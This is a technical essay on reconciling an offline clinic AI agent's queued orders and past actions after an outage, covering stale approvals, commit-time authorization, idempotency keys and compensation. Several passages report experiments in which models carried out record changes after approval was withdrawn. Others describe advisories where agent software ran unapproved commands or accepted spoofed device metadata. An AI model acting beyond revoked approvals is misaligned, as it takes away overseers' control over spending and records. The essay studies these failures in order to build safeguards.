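At hour 36 of the storm, clinic A's link returns, and four queued orders are waiting on the agent's device. Sending them all immediately would be simplest but risky, because the supplier, the price or the need behind an order may have changed since the agent wrote it. Microsoft's IoT Edge software, which lets devices keep working away from the cloud, delivers stored messages as soon as the connection returns, in the sequence the device stored them. This works well for temperature readings, which remain true records of the time they were taken.

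### The order of work on reconnection

Head office and the device should go through five steps:

1. **Authenticate both sides.** The server and the device each prove their identity by signing a new single-use number from the other.
2. **Pause sensitive actions.** The agent keeps the refrigerator cold and records stock, but makes no new purchases.
3. **Upload the log.** Head office receives a copy of every entry since the last contact.
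4. **Fetch revocations and changed facts.** The device receives new supplier lists, prices and limits, and the gate applies all the revocations together.
5. **Consider the queue.** Head office's server checks each order against current records, then releases it, refuses it or sends it to a person.

Authentication has to cover the details a device reports about itself as well as its identity. GitLab's *Node reconnect metadata spoofing could bypass platform-based node command policy* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, software that runs an AI agent and passes commands to paired devices. A reconnecting device could misreport its type and qualify for more commands, because its signature did not cover that information. GitLab's *Node pairing reconnection could confuse approval scope state* (2026) gives a high severity rating to a second flaw, which could let a reconnecting device change OpenClaw's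 decision about the scope of an approval. Head office should therefore look up clinic A's permissions in its own records.

The agent uploads its log before downloading new facts because the last entries may exist only at the clinic, and a second failure could destroy them. Head office also needs to know what the clinic has spent before it can tell whether a queued order is affordable. A 1.5-megabyte log takes about three minutes to send at 64 kilobits per second. The revocations can wait that long because the agent has already stopped buying.

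If the link drops again partway through, the agent returns to its offline scope, minus any permission whose revocation has already arrived. The brief contact doesn't restart the 48 hours, so an attacker who cuts the link at this point gains no more than they would by keeping it down.

Head office should number its revocations so that the device can detect a missing one. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, blocks new high-risk actions if the sequence of permission changes has a gap. If it rejected requests while a participant was suspended, the sender has to confirm each one again before it is resubmitted. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed permissions, blocks actions if its information about revocations is older than a set limit.

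In Salas's version of this exchange, the device reports the last state it accepted, and the server returns the current state and any missing receipts. Only work that depends on a changed fact has to start again. Salas tried this on a simulated process for taking on a new vendor. When a tax rule changed midway, only the tax check ran again, and the legal check stayed valid in all three runs. But the server can compare only the facts that a proposal lists, so an order that doesn't list its supplier's approved status would look unaffected if that supplier were removed.

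### Why an earlier approval may no longer count

A person approves an action on the facts available at the time, and those facts can change while the action is queued. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a queued trading order that the system authorised under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version number rises to 42. The authority for the order no longer exists, even though nobody has edited the policy or withdrawn the approval. The system should refuse the order and, if anyone still wants the trade, authorise it again from the beginning. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies the same rule to an invoice. If someone blocks the vendor after a person has approved the payment, the approval no longer covers it.

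A check made at the start of a slow process can be out of date by the time the process acts. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this caused a major cloud outage in October 2025. One program confirmed that its plan for a database's network addresses was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second program applied an even newer plan. The first program relied on its old check and overwrote the newer plan with its own. A clean-up routine then deleted the older plan, which left the database with no addresses, and customers had trouble connecting for almost three hours. No AI agent was involved, but an order that is checked on Monday, queued, and sent on Wednesday can fail in the same way.

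*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how quickly approvals go out of date in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a network of sensors. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that were correct when given were wrong eight simulation steps later. Age alone was a poor guide to whether a verdict still held. In the sensor network, about 48% of all verdicts, including refusals, had changed after one step, and the share hardly rose after that. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight.

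Shraga and colleagues estimate how long an approval will last from two measurements:

useful life of an approval ≈ distance from the limit ÷ recent speed of change

Suppose gloves cost 5.80 euros and clinic A may pay up to 6. If the price has been moving by about 5 cents a day, the approval should last four days. At 20 cents a day, it should last one day, which is too short for a 36-hour outage. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it did so without lowering the system's performance score, whereas refusing every approval past a fixed age lowered the score from −960 to −1,200. The rule suits values that may drift towards a limit, such as prices, but it cannot predict sudden changes, such as the removal of an approved supplier, so head office has to check directly whether a supplier is still approved.

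### One complete justification for each action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a stricter rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that action. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it must show | Example for a queued order of dressings |
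|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone's approval is still in force and names this action | The manager has not withdrawn her approval |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval are still true | The supplier is still approved and the quote is still valid |
| Dependency | Everything that had to happen first has happened | Head office has received clinic A's log |
| Binding | The request matches what the person approved | The item, quantity, price and payee are the same |
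| Eligibility | The request comes by a route that is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the plan that produced the order |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding, and the organisation decides which of the others each kind of action requires.

All the evidence for releasing a queued action must belong to the same justification. Suppose the manager approves an order based on a supplier's seventh quote. The supplier then issues an eighth, and she approves the order on those terms too, but later withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force, and the second justification refers to the current quote. A checker that looked separately for a live approval and a current quote would find both and send the order, even though the only live approval is for the seventh quote. To prevent this, each piece of evidence must be labeled with the justification it belongs to. Santos-Grueiro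 produced this error only in constructed cases, so nobody knows how common it is.

An action can have several justifications, and one that has gone out of date doesn't invalidate another. If the medical director had separately approved the order on the eighth quote, the server could release it.

The check and the action also have to happen as a single step, or someone could revoke the approval in between. Santos-Grueiro tested a client program that fetched the current records from both the approval service and the ticket service just before making a change. It caught approvals that were already revoked, but missed every one revoked after the check. If one service holds both the approval and the record, it can lock them while it acts. This is harder with two separate services, so the approval service issues a reservation, a permit for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The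 other service uses up the reservation in the same step as the change.

Revoking the original approval doesn't cancel a reservation that the service has already issued, but the delay has a limit:

time from issuing a reservation to using it ≤ τ + 2ε

Here τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error in either service's clock. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and clocks accurate to within one second, an approval could still take effect for up to 32 seconds after someone revokes it. In a test with a simulated clock, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 and someone revoked the approval at tick 11. The reservation worked until tick 12 and failed at tick 13.

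A shorter lifetime leaves less time for this, but more reservations expire unused. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none finished within a tenth of a second, but all finished within ten seconds if they were changing different records.

A disconnected device cannot request a reservation, so clinic A's 48-hour scope allows a much longer delay. Once the link returns, the charity no longer has to allow that delay, because it can send every queued order through head office's server, which issues a reservation lasting a few seconds for each order that passes its checks. This works only if the clinic's device cannot send a queued order straight to a supplier.

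### Approvals that failed in real products

Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, which all let an AI agent run commands on a computer. The makers have since fixed all the flaws described. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, Cursor showed the user a command and ran it with arguments that were hidden on the screen. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. In one, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

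One of the five is almost exactly clinic A's problem. GitHub's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026) describes how OpenClaw could queue an action for a paired device and deliver it later without checking it against rules the operator had tightened in the meantime. Since version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw checks the action again on delivery. Santos-Grueiro points out that the device acts only after delivery, so the fixed version still leaves a gap between the check and the action.

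The advisories show that these errors occur in widely available software, but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro selected cases that fitted a set of rules.

### How agents respond when their authority changes

An agent might be able to notice a change itself and hold the order back. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks that ended in a lasting update to a record, such as a ticket. The instructions allowed the update only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through each run, the person or service in charge withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received either a factual notice, a tool for checking the current status, or no signal.

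The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task by making an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

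Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

Without a signal, some failures were unavoidable because nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. But in 14 of the 36 runs, an ordinary reading tool would have shown it, and four of the models still made unauthorised changes in 8 to 13 of those runs. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and after the change GPT did so in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. Qwen did poorly with notices largely because, in 12 of the 15 failures, it had sent its own change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

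In a second experiment, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had to fix bugs in a software library, test the code and publish it. The owner withdrew approval to publish to the live site after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked every attempt to publish to the live site. The agent then published to a separately approved test site in 11 of the 12 runs, as its instructions suggested, and stopped in the other. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing had changed.

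A better model would not always help. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can hold an action until a person approves it and then carry it out. When Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts while actions were waiting, LangChain still carried out all 28. The model did not run between the change and the action, so it could not have stopped them. In matching runs with a check at the moment of action, the system blocked all 28.

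Santos-Grueiro's experiments did not include a lost connection, so applying their results to outages is an inference. The changes came in the middle of short, invented tasks, each run once per condition, and the experiments did not cover recovery after an approval service had failed. Still, clinic A's agent is in the same position as the agents that received no signal, because news from head office cannot reach it. Fetching the revocations before looking at the queue would put it in the notice condition, in which every model did better. The charity shouldn't rely on this alone, because Qwen, the closest of the five to a model that clinic A could run on its own device, still made unauthorised changes in 15 of 36 runs. Head office's server should therefore make the final check, whatever the agent concludes.

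### When a queued message expires

An order that has waited too long should expire even if nobody has revoked anything. *Offline Delivery and Reachability for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes rules for this. It is an individual's first draft, published through the IETF in August, and is not a standard.

Under the draft, a server answers for an agent that is offline on purpose. It replies to the sender that the agent is asleep, whether the message was stored and, if known, when to try again. If the queue is full, the server has to report that separately so that the sender doesn't mistake a refusal for a stored message. The draft suggests limits of 500 messages in total, 50 from any one sender and seven days in the queue.

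When the agent wakes, it has to check each message's signature, purpose and expiry time before acting on it. The check uses the time the message leaves the queue, so a message that was valid when it arrived can fail. The agent also rejects any message whose ID it has seen before, and keeps its list of used IDs through a restart. It removes messages that fail so they don't block the ones behind them. Even a valid message must not trigger a payment, the disclosure of a secret or an irreversible change merely because it has left the queue.

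A message can have two expiry times, one set by the queue and one set for the message itself. Clinic A needs both. With only the seven-day queue limit, an urgent request for a cooling unit could go out almost a week after the emergency. But a short queue limit can lose data. Messages in Microsoft's IoT Edge expire after two hours by default, so a device offline for 36 hours would lose 34 hours of temperature readings unless someone had raised the limit. Readings should be able to stay in the queue for a long time. An order should expire when the quote ends, when the stored facts become too old, or when the goods would arrive too late to be useful, whichever comes first.

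Chapman's draft has two gaps that matter for a clinic. It doesn't require anyone to tell the sender that a message has expired, so a nurse might assume an expired order was still on its way. The charity should keep a record of every expired order and show it to the staff. The draft's standard procedure can also lose a message, because the software may delete it from the queue and then crash before the agent has stored it. The draft also permits keeping the message until the agent has accepted it, which is safer. Clinic A should do this and use the identification number to reject duplicates.

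### Four queued orders

By hour 36, the invented clinic's queue contains these orders:

| Order | Status when queued | What has changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressings from supplier Y, 300 euros | The manager approved it just before the storm | Nothing relevant | Release |
| Antibiotics from supplier X, 280 euros | The manager approved it just before the storm | Head office removed supplier X at hour 10 | Refuse, and draft a new order |
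| Eight boxes of insulin from the regional store | Awaiting approval | Head office has reserved six of the ten boxes for clinic B | Ask a person |
| Rental of a portable cooler, 400 euros | Awaiting approval, with a 12-hour expiry | The order expired at hour 24 | Do not send |

Head office's server can release the dressings order without new approval from the manager, because her original approval is still in force, supplier Y is still on the list, the quote is valid until Friday and the clinic is still short of dressings.

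Nobody withdrew the manager's approval for the antibiotics order, so a check that the approval still stands would pass. The order fails because one of its premises is false. The agent can find the same antibiotics at supplier Z for 310 euros, but it can't apply the old approval to an order with a different payee and price, so it drafts the new order for the manager to decide on.

When the agent wrote the insulin request at hour 3, its copy of the stock record showed ten boxes. Only four are available now. The agent should not simply reduce the request to four, because the clinic still needs eight and the other boxes are promised to clinic B's patients. A qualified person has to decide how to divide the boxes.

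At hour 12, when the main refrigerator was warming, the agent queued an order to rent a cooler. The rental company and its price haven't changed, but the nurse has since moved the vaccines to the backup refrigerator, which is working. If the backup had also failed, she would need a cooler even more, and the expired order would be a reason to make a new request immediately.

The server should release orders one at a time, because each one can change the facts the next one depends on. At clinic A, for example, paying for the dressings reduces the money available for the antibiotics. In one of Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, all five models sent two changes together, both with approvals for version 7 of a record. The first change turned the record into version 8, so the second approval no longer applied, but LangChain made both changes anyway.

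This can also block harmless orders if the premises are too broad. An approval that requires the remaining budget to be exactly 1,480.40 euros fails after any other purchase, while one that requires at least 300 euros remains valid as long as that much is left. Santos-Grueiro compared the two approaches in nine cases where only irrelevant facts had changed. All nine actions went through when the evidence was tied to the relevant facts, but none did when it was tied to a counter for the whole service.

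Precise premises also save the manager's attention. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that asking people to reapprove things too often tires them and leads them to grant broad, lasting permissions. If every order came back to her after every outage, she might start approving them without reading them. In this queue, she has one new order to consider, for the antibiotics, and the insulin order goes to someone with medical authority.

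Three clinics can get through their queues in minutes, but thousands of devices reconnecting at once can overload the server. During the 2025 AWS outage, the system that managed physical servers lost its leases on many of them. When the database recovered, the system tried to renew all the leases, but renewals took so long that they timed out. Each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Restoring all the leases took three hours from the database's recovery. An operator with a large fleet should limit how many devices can reconnect at once and let those with urgent medical orders go first.

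## Settling the actions already taken

Head office can still stop a queued order, but not one the agent has already placed. When clinic A's link returns, the agent's log holds 20 actions from the outage, and head office has to decide what to do about each. This process, called reconciliation, involves comparing the agent's offline actions with current records and permissions and settling every difference.

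Whether the agent had permission to act and what happened are separate questions. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), which proposes a way to test services that mix software with physical work, separates them because a supplier can acknowledge an order while people still dispute whether the goods arrived. It calls a record "reconciled" when it is the best factual account that the responsible people accept for now, under rules they declared beforehand. If new evidence appears, they add a new entry and keep the old one.

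### Five classes of action

Head office's server can sort the log by asking these questions about each action, in order:

1. Does anyone know whether the action took effect? If not, its outcome is unknown.
2. Did the scope on the device allow it, after any revocations that had already arrived? If not, it was outside the scope.
3. Had head office withdrawn the permission by then? If so, the agent acted after a revocation that its device could not have known about.
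4. Had a premise changed before the agent acted? If so, the permission stood but rested on an outdated fact.
5. If none of these applies, the action is valid.

For the invented clinic, the result is:

| Class | Actions | Example | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 14 | Gloves from supplier X at hour 5 | Keep, and check a sample |
| Premise changed | 3 | Syringes bought at hour 8, although head office had sent some at hour 6 | Accept or return |
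| After revocation, before the device could know | 1 | Painkillers from supplier X at hour 14 | Limit the harm and seek a refund |
| Outside the scope | 1 | 30 euros to a courier who is not on the list of payees | Pause purchases and find the fault |
| Unknown outcome | 1 | 90 euros to supplier Z for a refrigerator fan, interrupted when the card reader lost power | Keep the money reserved and look for evidence |

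To sort actions this way, the server needs a record of which version of the scope allowed each action and when head office made each revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the version of the permission behind every operation and checking whether anyone has revoked it. The times of the action and the revocation come from different clocks, which may disagree. If a purchase appears to come 30 seconds before a revocation but the clocks could differ by a minute, nobody can establish which came first, and head office should treat the purchase as if it came after the revocation.

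The class shows whether the agent had authority to act, not whether the action could cause harm. The glove purchase counts as valid because supplier X was still approved at hour 5. Head office removed the supplier at hour 10 because some of its medicines were counterfeit, so any medicine that clinic A bought from it earlier also needs checking, even if the purchase was valid.

### Payments that may or may not have gone through

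Supplier Z's driver left the fan at the clinic, but nobody there knows whether the 90-euro payment went through. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three ways to get this wrong. If the agent pays again and the first payment went through, supplier Z receives 180 euros. If the agent assumes the payment went through and it didn't, supplier Z receives nothing. If the agent asks for a refund to be safe, the charity may get back 90 euros it never paid.

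Assuming that the payment failed is a mistake even if the agent doesn't repeat it. The gate would return 90 euros to the budget, and the agent could spend the money on something else before the first payment appeared on the card statement. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling companies' AI agents, therefore counts the allowance as used while an outcome is unknown. Asking about the outcome never resends the action or restores the allowance.

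After the connection returns, an empty card statement does not prove that the payment failed, because the card reader may have stored the payment without sending it yet. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking alone cannot resolve this uncertainty. A slow payment looks the same as one that never left the card reader, so an agent that finds no record of the payment and pays again may pay twice. Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay.

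Li tested nine models in almost 26,000 simulated tasks, with failures such as lost confirmations and late requests. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked before trying again. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of cases. When the network delivered a request twice without an error message, the duplication rate was 74%.

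A check that cannot detect a delayed request may be worse than no check. The leading models asked a person in 87% of cases when a service gave them no way to check whether an action had gone through, and 13% of the actions were duplicated. When they could check, they trusted the result, and around 30% were duplicated.

A unique reference number, often called an idempotency key, works much better. The service carries out the action for each number once and answers any repeat with the original result. In Li's tests, letting agents attach a number to every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, and the rest came from agents that left out the number at first or changed it when they retried. This is another reason for clinic A's gate to assign the numbers itself. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking gave the right result 84% of the time, while reference numbers that the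 software attached automatically gave it 94% of the time, in about a minute and a half.

However, the receiving service has to recognise the reference numbers. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) dropped the confirmation after an action had taken effect and found that simply retrying caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding reference numbers raised the share of correct wire transfers from 65% to 100%. Across all 12 tasks, though, duplicates fell only to 45%, because only three of the services tracked the numbers. The main tests used two small models from 2024, which are weaker than those in Li's study but closer to what clinic A could run by itself.

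In an ordinary distributed database, an uncertain outcome is temporary because the machines follow a shared procedure to settle it. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an outside service follows no such procedure. The outcome can stay unknown until the service provides a lasting confirmation, answers a query about it, accepts a safe repeat or offers a refund process that first checks whether the payment happened. The standard labels on Model Context Protocol tools can indicate that a repeat is safe, but they have no place for a reference number, a way to check the outcome or a way to compensate.

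At clinic A, someone can phone supplier Z. The charity can also ask its card issuer how long a stored payment remains valid. If the limit is seven days and the payment is not on the statement on the eighth day, that is good evidence that it failed, and head office can pay for the fan under a new reference number.

### Four policies in *Permission to Retry*

Withdrawing an agent's permission makes it harder to settle an action whose outcome is unknown. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, October 2026) starts with the example of a refund. A service pays the refund, but the confirmation gets lost and the program that requested it crashes. Before a replacement program takes over, the permission to make refunds is withdrawn. The replacement has to work out whether it may send anything and what it can conclude about the first attempt.

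Marla and Bhatnagar ran 336 scripted test histories on LangGraph and Temporal, two systems that save a program's progress so that it can resume after a crash. Each history combined one of 14 event sequences, one of three types of payment service and one of four recovery policies, giving 168 histories per system, 42 of them for each policy. The sequences included lost confirmations, late payments, and permissions that expired or changed before the first attempt. One type of service ignored repeated reference numbers for a limited time, another could report what it had done, and the third could do neither. A hidden ledger recorded what the service did, and a checker compared each program's conclusion with it.

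The results were the same on both systems:

| Recovery policy | Passed, out of 42 | Refund completed correctly | Refund correctly refused | Outcome left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new reference number, relying on the old permission | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Check that the permission is current, then send again with a new number | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the original number | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
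| Look up the first attempt and never send again | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Under the first policy, the program reported 27 refunds as successful, but 12 of them had gone out more than once. Checking the permission stopped repeats after it was revoked, but six refunds still went out twice, because a current permission doesn't show whether the first attempt worked.

Reusing the original reference number prevented some duplicates. It failed when the service did not track the numbers or had already deleted them, and in some histories the program sent a refund again after losing its permission. Numbers are more likely to have been deleted after a long outage. If supplier Z's bank keeps reference numbers for 24 hours, repeating a payment request 36 hours after the first attempt would make a second payment.

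The policy that passed every history treated looking up a refund and issuing one as separate permissions, so the program could still check an old refund after losing the right to make new ones. The charity should separate its permissions in the same way, or revoking the agent's right to buy would also stop it from finding out what it had bought. If the program had stored the confirmation before the crash, it could finish the job even when the service offered no way to look up past refunds. This is why clinic A's gate stores each receipt.

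The best policy scored 42 out of 42 but did not settle every refund. Correctly refusing a refund counted as a pass, and so did leaving the outcome unknown with the money still reserved. In the 27 histories where the first attempt was legitimate, the policy completed 21 refunds and left six unresolved. In three of the six, the service could neither report an outcome nor recognise a repeat, and in the other three the payment was still on its way.

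The study is also limited to one kind of refund, with simulated services and no language model, so it does not show what an AI agent would choose to do. Marla and Bhatnagar wrote the policies, the services and the checker, and all four policies ran on shared code, so the agreement between the two systems is unsurprising. Some of the failures depend on their rule that every repeat needs a current permission, which other designs do not require. They selected the histories rather than sampling them from real use, so the scores cannot show how often each policy would fail in practice. They did not test two programs trying to recover the same refund at once.

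The study supports clinic A's rule of keeping the 90 euros reserved until someone finds out what happened. Its reasoning is more persuasive than its scores, because the reasoning follows from the limits on what a program can observe.

### Detecting conflicting records

Clinic A's stock record may also disagree with head office's copy. The simplest way to find conflicts is to give each record a version number and require every change to include the number of the version it was based on. *HearthNet* (2026), a system in which several agents run a smart home, applies this check to commands. In all five trials, the system rejected a restarted agent's attempt to repeat a command based on an earlier state of the house. The agent had to fetch the current state and a new lease before trying again.

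A single version number works when one central copy approves every change. When several sites write offline, each record needs a separate counter for each site. Suppose the counters for clinic A, clinic B and head office stand at (4, 2, 7) when the storm begins. Clinic A changes the record once, which gives (5, 2, 7), while head office's own change gives (4, 2, 8). The rule is:

X is an earlier version of Y if no counter in X is higher than the same counter in Y

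X and Y conflict if neither is an earlier version of the other

Clinic A's copy is ahead in the first position and head office's is ahead in the last, so the two changes conflict. The comparison needs no clocks, but it can flag a conflict where none exists, for example if clinic A changed an item's quantity and head office changed only its shelf number.

It can also miss a conflict between separate records. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and the two records don't conflict, but together they exceed the budget by 100 euros. So after combining the records, the server has to check every rule that covers more than one of them, such as the charity's total budget.

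### Data that merges automatically

Conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs, let some kinds of data merge without anyone choosing between versions. Marc Shapiro and three colleagues formally defined them in 2011, and Apple's Notes app uses them to combine edits that people make offline.

A simple CRDT can count how many boxes of gloves the clinics have used. Each clinic raises only its own counter. To merge two copies, the software takes the higher value in each position, and then adds the positions together:

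merged counter for clinic i = max(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

total = sum of the merged counters

If clinic A's copy lists 9 boxes for clinic A and 4 for clinic B, and head office's copy lists 3 and 5, the merged copy keeps the larger number for each clinic, 9 and 5, for a total of 14. The result is the same whichever copy arrives first, and receiving a copy twice changes nothing. Once all sites have received the same updates, they have the same total.

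Copies of a record can agree and still be wrong. If a CRDT added up the insulin reservations from the earlier example, six boxes for clinic B and eight for clinic A, every copy would agree on 14 boxes, although the store has only ten. The boxes still need to be divided beforehand, even if the records are merged afterwards.

Another common rule keeps whichever change has the latest timestamp and silently discards the other. If clinic A's clock runs slow, the wrong change may be kept. If the agent's scanner recorded eight boxes and the nurse counted seven, no merging rule can determine which count is right, so somebody has to check the shelf.

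CRDTs work well for temperature readings, log entries and running totals with no upper limit. For everything else, the charity should decide before an outage which evidence to prefer. It could use the card issuer's record to settle whether a payment happened, a physical count for stock levels, and head office's records for permissions. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* requires a written, numbered version of these rules whenever people have to reconcile disputed facts. Otherwise, two sites could settle identical disputes differently without anyone noticing.

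### Reversing an action

Once head office knows what happened, it may want to undo some of it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact reversal. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have permission to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. These conditions can hold for a refrigerator setting but not for a payment to a courier.

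Restoring the earlier state can destroy work that other people have done since. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files that had since been edited, they erased the later edits in all eight cases. A three-way merge compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one. In the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, it removed the agent's change and kept the later edit. In the four where they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

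Undoing an agent's action can also remove work that someone else added later, and the restored record may not show the loss. In one database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added afterwards. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing it with the backup would not have revealed the loss. In the version-control program Git, a colleague added a change after the agent's, and undoing the latest change removed the colleague's from the current history and kept the agent's.

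One of clinic A's actions whose premise had changed was a stock entry under an item number that head office had retired. Restoring the stock record from before the storm would fix the number but erase 36 hours of the nurse's entries. Head office should correct only the affected entry, after confirming that nobody has changed it since.

### Compensating for an action

Compensation offsets an irreversible action with a new one, as a refund offsets a payment. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction divided into steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it.

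*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. Its software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the earlier calls in reverse order. The order matters because a later action may depend on an earlier one. If clinic A had booked a courier to collect an order, head office should cancel the courier before it cancels the order. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, handles related steps as a group for the same reason. It adds each compensation as a new entry and deletes nothing, so the original action stays available for an audit.

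Head office needs links between actions and the facts behind them to find everything that depends on a bad record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, recommends attaching a reference to every outside effect, showing which records justified it. If the insulin count at hour 3 was wrong, the charity could then list the orders that relied on it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey include any way to roll back an agent's changes.

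A documented compensation may still not work. When Waghmare and Sufi used the documented way to undo a Git change during a merge, the files came back, but the record of the unfinished merge was lost in both tests. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that cancels a trip and finds that the flight is non-refundable. Even a successful compensation can leave effects behind. For example, a supplier may already have acted on an offer that the agent later withdraws. When Li graded agents, he counted duplicates even if the agents later compensated for them, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

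*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the faulty information or changes. Restoring the agent's own saved state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or a policy, so a restored agent would have repeated it. The sample contained only failures, and an AI model classified them, so these figures do not show how often recovery works in general, but they suggest that restarting clinic A's agent from a backup would leave many problems unsolved.

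Compensation software can fail too. If Perera and colleagues' system cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Clinic A should instead assume that there were side effects and send the case to a person. If a compensation fails partway through, the system stops and reports the error, so some of the earlier actions remain in place.

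Sources disagree about whether a compensation needs new permission. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a rule that allows an action also allows its compensation if the condition behind the action later becomes false. This avoids delay when an agent has to cancel something quickly. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats compensation as a separate action with its own permissions, dependencies and possible failures. The second approach is safer for the charity when compensation costs money or affects someone else, for example when cancelling an order incurs a fee or returning medicines leaves a patient without any.

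A refund request can also get lost, leaving the charity with a second unknown outcome. Each compensation therefore needs its own reference number and log entry, and the original money should count as spent until the refund arrives.

### Accepting an action and telling people about it

Leaving the action in place is often the best remedy. Clinic A now has twice as many syringes as it needs, but returning them would cost more than using them slowly. It also paid the old price for soap, which was a few cents too much. A reviewer can accept both purchases, recording her name, the facts she saw and her reason. The purchases stay in the "premise changed" class so the charity can still count how often its agents rely on outdated facts.

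She may also accept the 30-euro courier payment if the delivery was useful. Legally this may amount to ratification, but it doesn't repair the gate that let the payment through. Clinic A's purchasing should stay paused until someone finds the fault, and head office should check whether the other two gates have the same one.

The painkillers need a quicker response because patients may already have taken some. The order of work might be:

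1. The nurse locks away the remaining boxes.
2. She uses the clinic's own records to find out who received any, since the agent has no patient names.
3. A doctor decides what to tell those patients and contacts them.
4. Head office reports the suspected counterfeits to the medicines regulator.
5. Head office asks supplier X for a refund.

The refund comes last because it is the only step that can wait. No later action can take back medicine a patient has swallowed, so honest information is the remedy that matters. Nobody can undo a disclosure either, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that blocking an agent's access to a source does not remove information the agent has already copied. If an agent discloses personal data covered by EU law, the organisation responsible generally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely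 to put anyone at risk.

Other people may need to know about smaller differences. Supplier Z should hear that the fan payment is uncertain before it sends a reminder or a second bill. Clinic staff should see which of their agent's purchases head office accepted, or they may order the same goods again.

### How many cases reviewers can handle

Clinic A's six exceptions would take one reviewer a few minutes, apart from the painkillers. A larger operator could have far more. Suppose that 500 sites lose their connection in the same storm and that each returns with a log like clinic A's. That makes 10,000 actions, of which 7,000 are valid and 3,000 go to a person:

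3,000 items ÷ 120 items an hour = 25 hours

A reviewer who handles 120 items an hour has 30 seconds for each. At that rate, five reviewers could clear 3,000 items in five hours if nothing else arrived. If each item took five minutes, the same five people would need 50 hours each. Waymo had a similar backlog during the San Francisco blackout, when many vehicles needed the same few people at once.

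The operator can shorten the queue by setting rules beforehand. Half of the 3,000 items are actions whose premise has changed. If 1,350 of these are small purchases that the site would have needed anyway, the server could accept them automatically, which leaves 1,650. If the 500 purchases after a revocation all involve one supplier, a reviewer can decide once what to do about them. About 1,150 decisions then remain, or less than ten hours' work, though each site still has to find out who received the goods from that supplier.

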